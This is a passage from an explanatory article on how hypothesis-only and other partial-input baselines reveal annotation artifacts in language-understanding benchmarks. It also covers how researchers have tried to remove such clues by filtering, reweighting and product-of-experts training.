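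Models trained on data with strong clues did not always ignore the rest of the input. SQuAD2.0 is a question-answering test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. Models trained on its questions with unrelated passages, into which the researchers had pasted the answers, scored up to 98.5 percent. But models trained normally on SQuAD2.0 changed their answer more than 97 percent of the time when the passage changed. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high score on partial input is a poor guide to how a model behaves when given the full input. Low scores were more informative, since models trained on data with weak clues mostly attended to the full input.

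Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that models don't ignore the context, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that some do to a degree, but their results are close. Both studies tested RoBERTa-base. In the first, it gave the right answer for 76 to 78 percent of the SNLI examples whose label became neutral. In the second, it changed its answer on 73 percent of the MNLI examples. The first study compared its result with the near-zero score of a model that ignores the premise, and the second with the 100 percent of a model that always uses it. In both, RoBERTa-base used the premise most of the time but kept its first answer in a substantial minority of cases.

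Some of those unchanged answers may not come from the hypothesis alone. A model that labeled every unrelated pair a contradiction would be using both sentences, but the method would count it as inattentive whenever its first answer was "contradiction". Conversely, Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on word overlap could score almost perfectly, because random sentences share few words. The method also leaves out every example the model first labeled neutral, which is where Srikanth and Rudinger found the worst results.

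MNLI accuracy is a poor measure of attentiveness. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences, labelled neutral, to T5-large's training data, the share of answers that changed rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3 percent. For GPT-3, adding nine worked examples to a prompt that had contained only an instruction raised MNLI accuracy from 53.7 to 77.4 percent but lowered the share of answers that changed from 92.9 to 62.0 percent. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI examples during training, but they could not check.

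### When the baseline finds nothing

Conversely, a failed baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, by Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, includes two artificial datasets that show why. In the first, described earlier, the name of the label replaces the premise, so a hypothesis-only baseline would miss this artifact but a premise-only baseline would expose it.

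The second dataset defeats both baselines. The researchers put one of three code words (A, C or E) in front of each premise and one of three others (B, D or F) in front of each hypothesis. The pair of code words determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
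| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and once in every column, so knowing only that the premise has A, or only that the hypothesis has D, leaves three equally likely labels. Knowing both words determines the label. If the examples contain nothing but the code words, neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only baseline can beat chance, but a model that sees both parts can score 100 percent without understanding any language.

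Real datasets don't contain code words, but Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in SNLI. When they added the last noun of the premise to the input of a hypothesis-only BERT, its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent. That gain equals 15 percent of the model's Hard subset, the examples it got wrong without the noun. BERT scored 88.3 percent with the whole premise, so the noun alone accounted for about a quarter of the improvement from the full premise.

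In one example, the premise describes a young boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is that he is crying. Given only the hypothesis, the model answered "entailment". Given the hypothesis and the word "camera", it correctly answered "contradiction". The closest training examples paired captions about children and cameras with hypotheses about crying, and were labeled as contradictions.

Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the word would seem useless to a person. That is debatable, since people usually smile for cameras, so "camera" is weak evidence against crying. In another of their examples, the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, and the extra word is "train", from a premise about a boy with a toy train. A single noun can be a small piece of real evidence. But a model that answers from that noun hasn't understood the premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline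 can't reveal that the model is using it.

Running more baselines helps but can't settle the question. Feng and colleagues argue that anyone who could list every way to cheat in advance would in effect have written rules that solve the task.

### Asking a model that never saw the labels

A baseline can also fail because it had too little training data to learn the clues. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared several ways of collecting inference data and found that hypothesis-only models trained on the new data scored little better than chance on average. According to the paper, these results may not be informative because the training sets were small.

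In *SEA-NLI*, the dataset on Southeast Asian culture, two language models scored 21 to 29 percent when given only the hypotheses, without having been trained on them. *SEA-NLI* did train a word-counting classifier, but on complete pairs of premise and hypothesis, to remove easy examples while building the dataset.

A prompted model has had no chance to learn the dataset's clues, so its score shows only whether it can guess the label from general knowledge. That is useful for a dataset about culture, where some hypotheses might be true or false as a matter of fact, but it shows little about clues in the writing.

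Xu and Gao's tests show that the two methods can give very different results. The developers of one benchmark inserted a single error into each of 311 logs of an AI agent playing a text game. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step, so the rule "pick the last step with reasoning" found the error 99.7 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, prompted with an instruction, scored between 56 and 59 percent. Checking the benchmark only with prompted models would not have revealed the near-perfect clue.

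The researchers then trained two smaller models on the benchmark's labels, which scored 99.7 to 100 percent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, without moving the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The clue was the same for all the models, but only those trained on the labels depended on it.

A result in *SEA-NLI* suggests that the dataset's hypotheses contain some clues to their labels. A rule that labels the longest hypotheses as entailments, the shortest as neutral and the rest as contradictions scored 39 percent on the normal part of the dataset and 54 percent on the hard part, more than the prompted models scored on either part. *SEA-NLI* attributes the 54 percent to the large share of entailments in the hard part, and the 39 percent is only about six points above guessing. Still, a trained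 classifier could combine length with many other weak signals.

There is reason to expect such signals, because GPT-5.2 wrote the hypotheses, and hypotheses by earlier language models contained stronger clues than human ones. However, the instructions banned simple negation, vague words such as "might" and large differences in length, which should remove some of the usual clues. A direct test would be to train a classifier on some of the hypotheses and try it on the rest. With only 2,160 examples, a low score would be hard to interpret, but the developers generated more than 23,000 candidates and could train the classifier on those they discarded. An easier check would be to use a classifier trained on another dataset. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a naive Bayes model trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses correctly labelled 82 percent of GPT-4's.

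The table sets out what a researcher can conclude from each kind of result.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A trained hypothesis-only classifier beats the majority baseline | The dataset contains clues | Whether models with both sentences relied on them |
| A trained hypothesis-only classifier does no better than the majority baseline | This classifier found no clues with this much data | Whether a stronger model, more data or part of the premise would reveal some |
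| A prompted model does no better than chance without the premise | The model can't guess the labels from what it already knows | Whether the wording contains clues |
| A model with both sentences scores well on the Hard subset | It uses more than the clues the baseline found | Whether it draws valid inferences |
| A model's answer changes correctly when the premise changes | It uses the premise on these examples | Whether it uses the premise's meaning or a shortcut such as word overlap |
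| A model keeps its answer when an unrelated premise replaces the original | It probably relied on the hypothesis for these examples | How it handles the rest, and whether it treats unrelated sentences as contradictions |

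## Did other tests of language understanding have the same flaw?

Several did. By 2019, researchers had tried partial-input baselines on tests of story understanding, argument, reading comprehension and questions about photographs. In each area, at least one model scored far above chance without part of the input the test's makers considered essential. One reading test, SQuAD, passed this check easily, but models that did well on it were still easy to fool. Decades earlier, educational researchers had run much the same check on exams for people, with similar results.

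### Picking the ending without the story

Mostafazadeh and colleagues built the Story Cloze test in 2016 to measure commonsense understanding of stories. A system reads four sentences and chooses between two endings. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wants her to like him more. The right ending is that she finds this charming and gives him a second chance, and the wrong one is that John is happy about being rejected.

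The test's makers took more care than most. The same worker wrote both endings to each story, so differences between two people's styles could not reveal the answer. Each ending had to make sense on its own, and other workers rated the finished stories. The makers tried nine baselines, and all scored close to chance. A year later, the best published result was just over 60 percent, which made the test look hard.

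Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, without the stories. They chose features that mostly capture style: the length of the ending, short runs of characters, and word sequences with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its part of speech. The classifier was right 64.5 percent of the time when it judged one ending at a time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it chose whichever of the two endings looked more like a right one, it scored 72.4 percent, only 2.3 points below the best system of the time, while people score 100 percent.

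The differences in wording were small. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a common noun, and they used more negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more adjectives and infinitives, used "and" more often, and were slightly longer, at 8.75 words on average against 8.47. Having the same person write both endings removed differences between writers, but writing a right ending was still a different task from writing a wrong one.

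The nine baselines probably missed this because the intended training data consisted of complete stories with no wrong endings. Schwartz and colleagues instead trained on the development set, which has both right and wrong endings.

They also tested whether the style clues helped a model that did read the story. A language model, which estimates how probable a text is, scored each ending by this ratio:

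score(ending) = P(ending | story) / P(ending)

The division corrects for endings that are probable whatever the story. Choosing the ending with the higher ratio gave 67.7 percent accuracy, and adding the style features raised this to 75.2 percent, a new record. Using the story therefore added less than three points to the accuracy of style features alone. Later test makers knew of the problem, and SWAG, another ending-choice test, was built by filtering out wrong endings that a classifier could spot.

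Schwartz and colleagues thought that better instructions for writers might help. They gave the example of COPA, a test in which a system picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. COPA's writers had to be brief and avoid names and slang, and the style classifier scored only 53.2 percent on it. Schwartz and colleagues added that COPA's small size, 1,000 examples, could explain part of the low score. They were right to be cautious, because a 2019 study cited in *Beyond Leaderboards* found that some words in COPA's answer options correlate with the correct choice.

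### The argument that BERT did not need

Ivan Habernal and colleagues designed a test of whether a system can follow an argument. Each example has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. The system picks the warrant that makes the argument work. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), they tried a language model that compared only how probable the two warrants were as text, and it did no better than chance on the test set. They concluded that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

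Two years later, BERT scored 77 percent, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because many examples require facts about the world that the input doesn't supply. The comparison also overstates BERT's performance, since 77 percent was its best result in 20 training runs. The median was 71.2 percent, and in five runs it learned almost nothing.

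Niven and Kao first counted words. They measured a word's coverage, the share of examples in which it appears in only one of the two warrants, and its productivity, the share of those examples in which that warrant is the right one. The strongest single clue was "not", with a coverage of 64 percent and a productivity of 61. A program that picks the warrant containing "not" and otherwise guesses would score:

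0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.39 + 0.18 = 0.57

That is a weak clue, and it is even weaker in the test data, where the productivity of "not" is 52 percent, so the same program would score about 52 percent. BERT must have combined "not" with other clues. Niven and Kao list several, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot".

BERT trained on the warrants alone reached 71 percent in its best run. Adding the reason raised that score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains together to explain the six-point gap between the warrants-only score and BERT's best score with the full input. This is the weakest part of their case, because it compares the best of many runs. In the median run, adding the reason or the claim to the warrants lowered BERT's accuracy.

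Their rebalanced test is much more convincing. Habernal and colleagues built the task so that the reason supports the claim when combined with the right warrant, and the opposite claim when combined with the wrong one. Reversing the claim therefore reverses which warrant is correct, as in this slightly reworded example from the test.

| | Original example | Added copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google does no harm as a monopoly | Google does harm as a monopoly |
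| Reason | Nobody is forced to search with Google | Nobody is forced to search with Google |
| Right warrant | Rival search engines do not send users on to Google | Every rival search engine sends users on to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival search engine sends users on to Google | Rival search engines do not send users on to Google |

A model that uses only the warrants gets the same input in both versions, so it picks the same warrant each time and is right exactly once. It scores 50 percent, however subtle the clues it uses. Adding the reason does not help, because the reason is also the same in both versions. Only a model that takes the claim into account can do better.

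When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original data and tested it on the rebalanced set, its best score was 53 percent and its median was 50.5. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of the models they trained, but it doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the skill from other data. The training set had only 1,210 examples, and using the clues in it was an easier way to get the answer. When they rebalanced the training data too, BERT scored above chance, though they attributed this to other patterns linking words in the claims to words in the warrants.

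Niven and Kao called their new test set adversarial. Benjamin Heinzerling objected to the word in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, published in The Gradient, because adversarial examples normally mislead a model into a wrong answer. HANS does this to models that rely on a shortcut. The rebalanced argument test only makes the warrant clues uninformative, so a model that depends on them scores 50% rather than zero.

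### Reading comprehension with half the input missing

In a reading-comprehension test, a system answers questions about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, noticed that few papers reported how well a model could do without the question or without the passage. In five popular tests, they either gave each passage a random question or replaced the passage with an irrelevant one, then trained strong models of the time on the altered data.

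The table covers three tests that ask the system to fill in a blank, plus SQuAD, for which crowd workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The Children's Book Test (CBT) removes a word from a sentence in a story and gives the system the 20 sentences before it. Who-did-What and CNN remove a name from a sentence about a news event and supply an article on the same event. The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly, and for SQuAD only exact matches count as correct.

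| Test | Question only | Passage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, missing preposition | 56.9 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| CBT, missing verb | 55.7 | 36.0 | 52.5 |
| CBT, missing name | 50.6 | 40.8 | 74.9 |
| Who-did-What | 41.8 | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| CNN | 25.6 | 38.3 | 77.8 |
| SQuAD | 0.6 | 10.9 | 70.7 |

The story did not help the model fill in verbs or prepositions. That is not surprising, since the rest of a sentence usually narrows down a missing preposition better than the events of the previous page do. The model tested on these words was weaker than the one that filled in names, so a stronger model might have benefited from the story. On most parts of CBT, the weaker model also did about as well with only the last of the 20 sentences as with all of them.

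The fifth test, bAbI, is a set of 20 tasks that a program generated from templates with a vocabulary of about 150 words. On one task, a model scored 100 percent when given the passage with a random question. On another, it scored 91 percent from the question alone, compared with 93 percent from the passage and question together.

Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models did well on Who-did-What by memorising facts about particular people. The CNN dataset guards against this by replacing every name with a code, and models given incomplete input do score lower on it. Kaushik and Lipton think that tests built by a program are prone to such weaknesses because a team can build and publish one without anyone spending many hours reading the examples. They also worry that a paper introducing a test may be easier to publish if it leaves out a baseline that makes the test look easy.

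They single out SQuAD as unusually well designed. The question-only score of 0.6 percent makes the design look better than it is, because SQuAD answers are stretches of text from the passage. Without the real passage, the model had to find the answer among random words in which the researchers had scattered the answers to several questions. The passage-only score of 10.9 percent is better evidence that a model needs both the question and the passage.

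A test can require both the question and the passage without requiring much understanding. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already shown that SQuAD models often matched words between the question and the passage without checking whether the sentence answered the question. They added one irrelevant sentence to the end of each paragraph. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model correctly answered John Elway. It changed its answer to Jeff Dean after they added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.

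A program drafted these sentences by changing key words in the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It inserted a made-up answer of the right type and turned the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

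Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences on each question and kept the one that lowered the model's score the most. Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which here measures word overlap between the given answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because anyone who answers five versions of a question is likely to get one wrong. The fairer comparison adds a single sentence chosen at random. People then scored 89.2, a drop of about three points, while the models averaged 46.6, a drop of almost 29.

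When the four main models went wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time. They made fewer of these errors when the original paragraph contained a phrase from the question word for word, as one would expect of a system that matches words. Training one model on similar added sentences raised its score on them from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and a few names it had seen in training.

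### Answering questions about a picture without the picture

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced a test in which a system answers a free-form question about an image, such as what a man is doing or how many slices of pizza there are. They wanted to measure visual understanding together with common sense. They knew that some questions might be answerable without the image, so they told the crowd workers writing the questions to ask only ones that required the image, and to try to stump an imaginary smart robot.

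Agrawal and colleagues also checked how well people could answer without the images. People who saw only the questions scored 40.8 percent, against 83.3 percent for people who also saw the images, and the researchers took this as proof that the visual information was critical. Models trained on the questions alone did better than the question-only group, scoring up to 50.4 percent. The best model with both question and image scored 57.8 percent, so the image added about seven points. Always answering "yes" would have scored 29.7 percent. Unlike the trained models, the people had no chance to learn the question writers' habits, and neither did the prompted models in the last section.

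*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that the answer to a question about an image could often be guessed from the question's opening words. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39 percent of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87 percent of the time, mainly because workers wrote the questions while looking at the image, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does.

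Goyal and colleagues tried to make the image matter by looking for a second picture for each question, similar to the first but with a different answer. Workers chose the second picture from the 24 most similar images in the collection, but found none suitable for 22 percent of the questions. As with the reversed claims in the argument test, a model that ignores the image must get at least one of each pair wrong. The table shows how this change affected a question-only model and the winner of a 2016 competition.

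| | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| Competition winner, with image | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

Goyal and colleagues took the winner's six-point drop in the middle column as confirmation that such models had exploited patterns in the questions. The question-only model dropped by about seven points, so the winner's lead over it hardly changed. The winner evidently used the image as much as before and lost roughly the accuracy it had gained from the question patterns. In the last column, its lead grew from about 12 points to 16. Part of its recovery there came from having twice as much training data.

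The paired pictures give more direct evidence. Another model with access to the image gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9 percent of pairs when trained on the original data, and in 49.4 percent when trained on the balanced data. The correct answers were the same in only about 9 percent of pairs.

### Students who never saw the passage

Reading tests for people have the same problem, and education researchers studied it long before anyone trained a neural network on such a test. In 1964, Ralph Preston published a study of how well students could identify correct answers before reading the passage. In 1973–74, J. Jaap Tuinman examined the questions in five major tests for passage dependency, his term for how much answering them depends on reading the passage.

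The best-known dispute concerned the SAT, the American college-entrance exam. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager, Blackburn and Harris gave college undergraduates the reading questions without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard for ordinary test-takers tended to be hard without the passages too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading section largely measured something other than reading comprehension.

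The test makers did not deny the effect. According to Education Week (1994), Donald Powers and Susan Wilson studied a revised version of the exam before its introduction in 1994 by giving the questions without passages to 350 high-school juniors and comparing their answers with those of 10,000 students who had taken the full test in earlier trials. The juniors beat chance but did worse than the students with passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. Since the two groups took the test at different times, differences between them may account for some of the gap.

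Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, acknowledged that students can answer some questions without the passage even on carefully constructed exams. They found that the juniors looked for answers consistent with the other questions on the same passage, and used those questions and answers to work out what the missing text must have been about. That takes a good deal of verbal reasoning, so it reflects less badly on the test than guesswork or trick-spotting would.

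Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin of the Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT at the time, disputed Katz and colleagues' conclusion in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They reanalyzed the critical studies in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), with attention to how one question can help a student guess the answer to another. Katz and Lautenschlager held to their view in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, citing the high correlation between scores with and without passages. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, a later repeat on the revised exam, again found scores far above chance and judged more than 60 percent of the questions flawed.

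The correlation Katz and colleagues stressed, between scores with and without the passage, is consistent with either side's view. If the passage hardly matters, the two scores will correlate. They will also correlate if both depend on vocabulary, general knowledge and skill at drawing conclusions from text, which good readers have anyway.

These studies show that test questions can give away their answers even when no machine learning is involved. Professional test writers produced the SAT items, and the students had not trained on thousands of labelled examples. The results provide little evidence about the kind of clue that hypothesis-only classifiers found in SNLI, because the students used the content of the questions and options, and none of these studies tested whether a classifier could learn anything from the wording. Students' success without a passage also doesn't show that students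 who have one skip it. Checks for whether questions can be answered without the passage have never become universal, according to *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*.

### Writers, programs and general knowledge

The machine tests can be compared by how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains when part of the input is missing. On SNLI, fastText, given only the hypothesis, retained about 65 percent of DAM's advantage. Based on the figures above, this share varies widely across the other tests.

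| Test | Missing part | Share of the advantage that remains | Main source of the clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | Story | 91% | Writers |
| Argument reasoning (best runs) | Claim and reason | 79% | Writers |
| VQA, original version | Image | 74% | Writers and general knowledge |
| CBT, missing name | Story | 63% | Automatic construction |
| Who-did-What | Question | 61% | Automatic construction and general knowledge |
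| CNN | Question | 46% | Automatic construction |
| SQuAD | Question | 15% | Little found |

Writers leave clues when they have to write a sentence for a purpose, such as a wrong ending or a warrant that supports the opposite claim. These clues are the most similar to those in SNLI and MNLI. Human readers can sometimes notice them too, as in Story Cloze, according to a finding cited in *Beyond Leaderboards*.

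Tests built automatically contain clues that no person wrote. Some come from the program's rules. In bAbI, for example, the templates allow so few outcomes that a model can answer from the passage without seeing the question. Others come from ordinary text, which is predictable enough that a model can often fill in a blank without reading the story.

General knowledge makes some answers more likely than others, no matter who writes the question. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses the term "zero comprehension" for the extreme case, in which a test-taker can answer correctly from world knowledge without reading the passage. Better instructions to writers would not remove this kind of clue, because it lies in the subject matter. Relying on it is not always a fault either. Most bananas are yellow, so a system that expects them to be yellow has learned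 something true, but its correct answer about the color of a banana in a picture is not evidence that it can see.

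## Can the clues be removed from a dataset?

The clues can be removed only in part. Researchers have deleted the examples that contain clues, changed how models learn from them, rewritten them, and asked people to write examples that a model gets wrong. These methods weaken the clues they target, but they usually lower accuracy or leave less data, and some create new clues. Researchers disagree about whether a dataset with no clues would be worth having.

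### Deleting the giveaway examples

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the Easy examples from the training data can create a new clue. Suppose "no" appears in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of them contradictions. If a researcher deletes those 900, the remaining 100 are all neutral or entailments, and a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Deletion also removes examples that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance the clues across the labels, because the individual examples are correct and only their proportions are skewed.

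*HypoNLI* reports an experiment in which researchers deleted every SNLI training example containing a phrase that hinted at the label. They listed phrases of up to three words that appeared in at least 50 training hypotheses and occurred with one label more often than a chosen threshold. For comparison, they separately deleted the same number of examples at random. The table gives the accuracy of ESIM, a strong model from 2017. "Hard" test examples are those in which every listed phrase points to the wrong label.

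| Threshold | Training data kept | All test examples: targeted deletion | All test examples: random deletion | Hard: targeted deletion | Hard: random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.4% | 86.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| 70% | 43.8% | 83.8 | 85.9 | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| 60% | 19.8% | 78.6 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 62.2 |
| 50% | 4.0% | 65.3 | 76.8 | 53.8 | 48.9 |
| No deletion | 100% | 87.6 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 68.2 |

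Targeted deletion always beat random deletion on the Hard examples, but only the two mildest filters beat training on the full dataset there, by 2.7 and 0.6 points, and both lowered the overall score. A smaller gap between Easy and Hard accuracy doesn't prove better inference. The strictest filter cut the gap from 29 points to about 9, mainly because accuracy on the Easy examples fell from 97.6 to 62.5 percent.

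### Filtering against a model

Some dataset builders use a model to find examples that are too easy and filter them out before release. The best-known case is *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene. In one question, reprinted in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019), a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. The right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one wrong ending is that she sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll.

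A program wrote the wrong endings, so a classifier might have spotted them by their style. Rowan Zellers and colleagues countered this with adversarial filtering. They generated far more wrong endings than they needed, trained a committee of models to tell right endings from wrong, replaced the wrong endings that the committee spotted easily, and repeated the process.

The best model tested when SWAG was released scored 59 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. BERT soon scored 86. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) list five more filtered tests on which scores rose after release, including SWAG's successor HellaSwag, where they went from 47 to 93 percent. They describe an arms race in which builders filter harder and larger models find subtler clues. The scores alone don't prove that larger models find subtler clues, because BERT may also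 have learned more than the filtering models about how scenes unfold.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured the clues in 11,990 four-option legal questions that Ukraine published for testing candidates for appellate judgeships. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the options without the question, eight times in random orders. The model scored 38.3 percent and got 1,419 questions right all eight times, while guessing would produce fewer than one such question. Ovcharov then dropped every question the model had answered correctly five or more times and tested other models on the remaining 8,128.

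| Model | Options only, questions kept | Options only, questions dropped | Question and options, questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4 | 80.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 78.9 | 95.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 61.0 | 54.0 |

The filter did find questions with clues to their answers, since the other models also did well on those it dropped. But GPT-5.6 still got half of the remaining questions right without seeing them. Haiku scored 20.4 percent, below chance, because the filter favoured questions where Haiku prefers a wrong option.

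Some models score above chance because they favor an answer position that is correct more often than the others. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2 percent because it answered A 92 percent of the time and A is right for 29 percent of the questions. Ovcharov subtracted what each model's position preference would earn by itself. This left GPT-5.6 with an advantage of 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24.0, GPT-5.4 with 10.5 and Sonnet 4.6 with 8.1, while the other 14 models had at most 3.1.

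Unlike "nobody" in SNLI, these clues can reflect knowledge that the exam is meant to test. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option says "various" instead of "minor", which is not the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code. A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may know the law, but it has not shown that it can apply that law to a question. Ovcharov found no sign that the models had memorised the questions themselves. Models that could reproduce a hidden wrong option almost word for word did no better on those questions.

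Ovcharov also replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions, and Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent. Ovcharov calls the new set just as exploitable, since one can rule out whatever Sonnet picks. That overstates it, because doing so and guessing among the other three options would score only about 28 percent.

The answer options in another legal exam set, LEXam, gave no clues to the correct answer. They only point to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii", so they mean nothing without the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 percent from the options alone. The study covers only one question bank and one filtering model. Ovcharov suggests filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller dataset.

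### Training around the clues

A researcher can also leave the data alone and change the training. The method known as product of experts combines two models, a hypothesis-only model that has already learned the clues and a main model that sees both sentences:

p(label) ∝ p_main(label | premise, hypothesis) × p_clue(label | hypothesis)

The symbol ∝ means that the three products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model, to fit the combined prediction to the correct labels. Afterwards the researcher uses the main model without the hypothesis-only model.

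Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping", and the hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label one third, so the combined probabilities are also 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label. If that label is contradiction, the penalty is 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so the example changes the main model little. If the label is entailment, the penalty is 3.00, and training pushes the main model strongly towards other evidence for entailment. The main model therefore gains little from learning the clue that the hypothesis-only model already uses.

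*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) compared several ways of combining the models. It argued that such training lets researchers keep using existing datasets and adjust the method as they learn which clues to avoid. But someone has to identify a clue before a model can be trained on it.

A related method weights each training example by 1/P(label | hypothesis). Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) used it in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, estimating the probability with BERT. A contradiction that BERT predicts from the hypothesis with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 1.1, while an example whose label BERT assigns a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 20. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this is equivalent to training on data in which the clues are balanced across labels.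 Very small probabilities produce very large weights, so they added a smoothing term, which makes the weights more equal as it grows.

The table shows the effect on DIIN, another strong model of the time, when trained on SNLI. SICK and JOCI are inference datasets whose hypotheses were not written to fit a label.

| Training | SNLI | SNLI Easy | SNLI Hard | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.0 | 93.5 | 73.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
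| Weighted, smoothing 0.1 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 76.0 | 53.5 | 47.8 |
| Weighted, smoothing 0.01 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 75.4 | 52.7 | 46.2 |

Weighting lowered scores on SNLI by three to eight points and raised them by at most about two anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to SNLI's test set, where models can score well by using the same clues as in the training set. Uneven weights also make training noisier, which may explain part of the drop.

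*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy. ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, scored 89.30 percent on SNLI with ordinary training and 89.10 percent with product-of-experts training, a difference of about 20 of the 9,824 test examples. Accuracy was effectively unchanged, since this difference is much smaller than the 1.2-point spread that McCoy and colleagues found among 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The share of examples on which the model gave the same label as a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 to 45.00 percent.

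Despite the title, the formula in the paper is a form of weighting:

weight = 1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε)

Confidence is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, right or wrong, and ε is a small constant. The formula therefore gives less weight to examples in which the clue is misleading, although these would teach a model not to rely on it. Product of experts and Zhang and colleagues' weights both emphasise these examples. The ablation that presents 1.5 as the best exponent is also simulated, according to its caption.

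The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right, which Mathew gives as 57.7 percent of the time in one place and 45.8 in another. The higher figure can't apply to this test, because two models that are right 89.1 and 57.7 percent of the time must agree on at least 46.8 percent of the examples. If the lower figure is correct, the retrained model agrees with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect model would. But then the hypothesis-only model missed many of the clues, since Román Jaimes got 61.6 percent with the same kind of network. At most, the study shows that the retrained model relied less on the clues a weak classifier can find.

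### Rewriting examples in pairs

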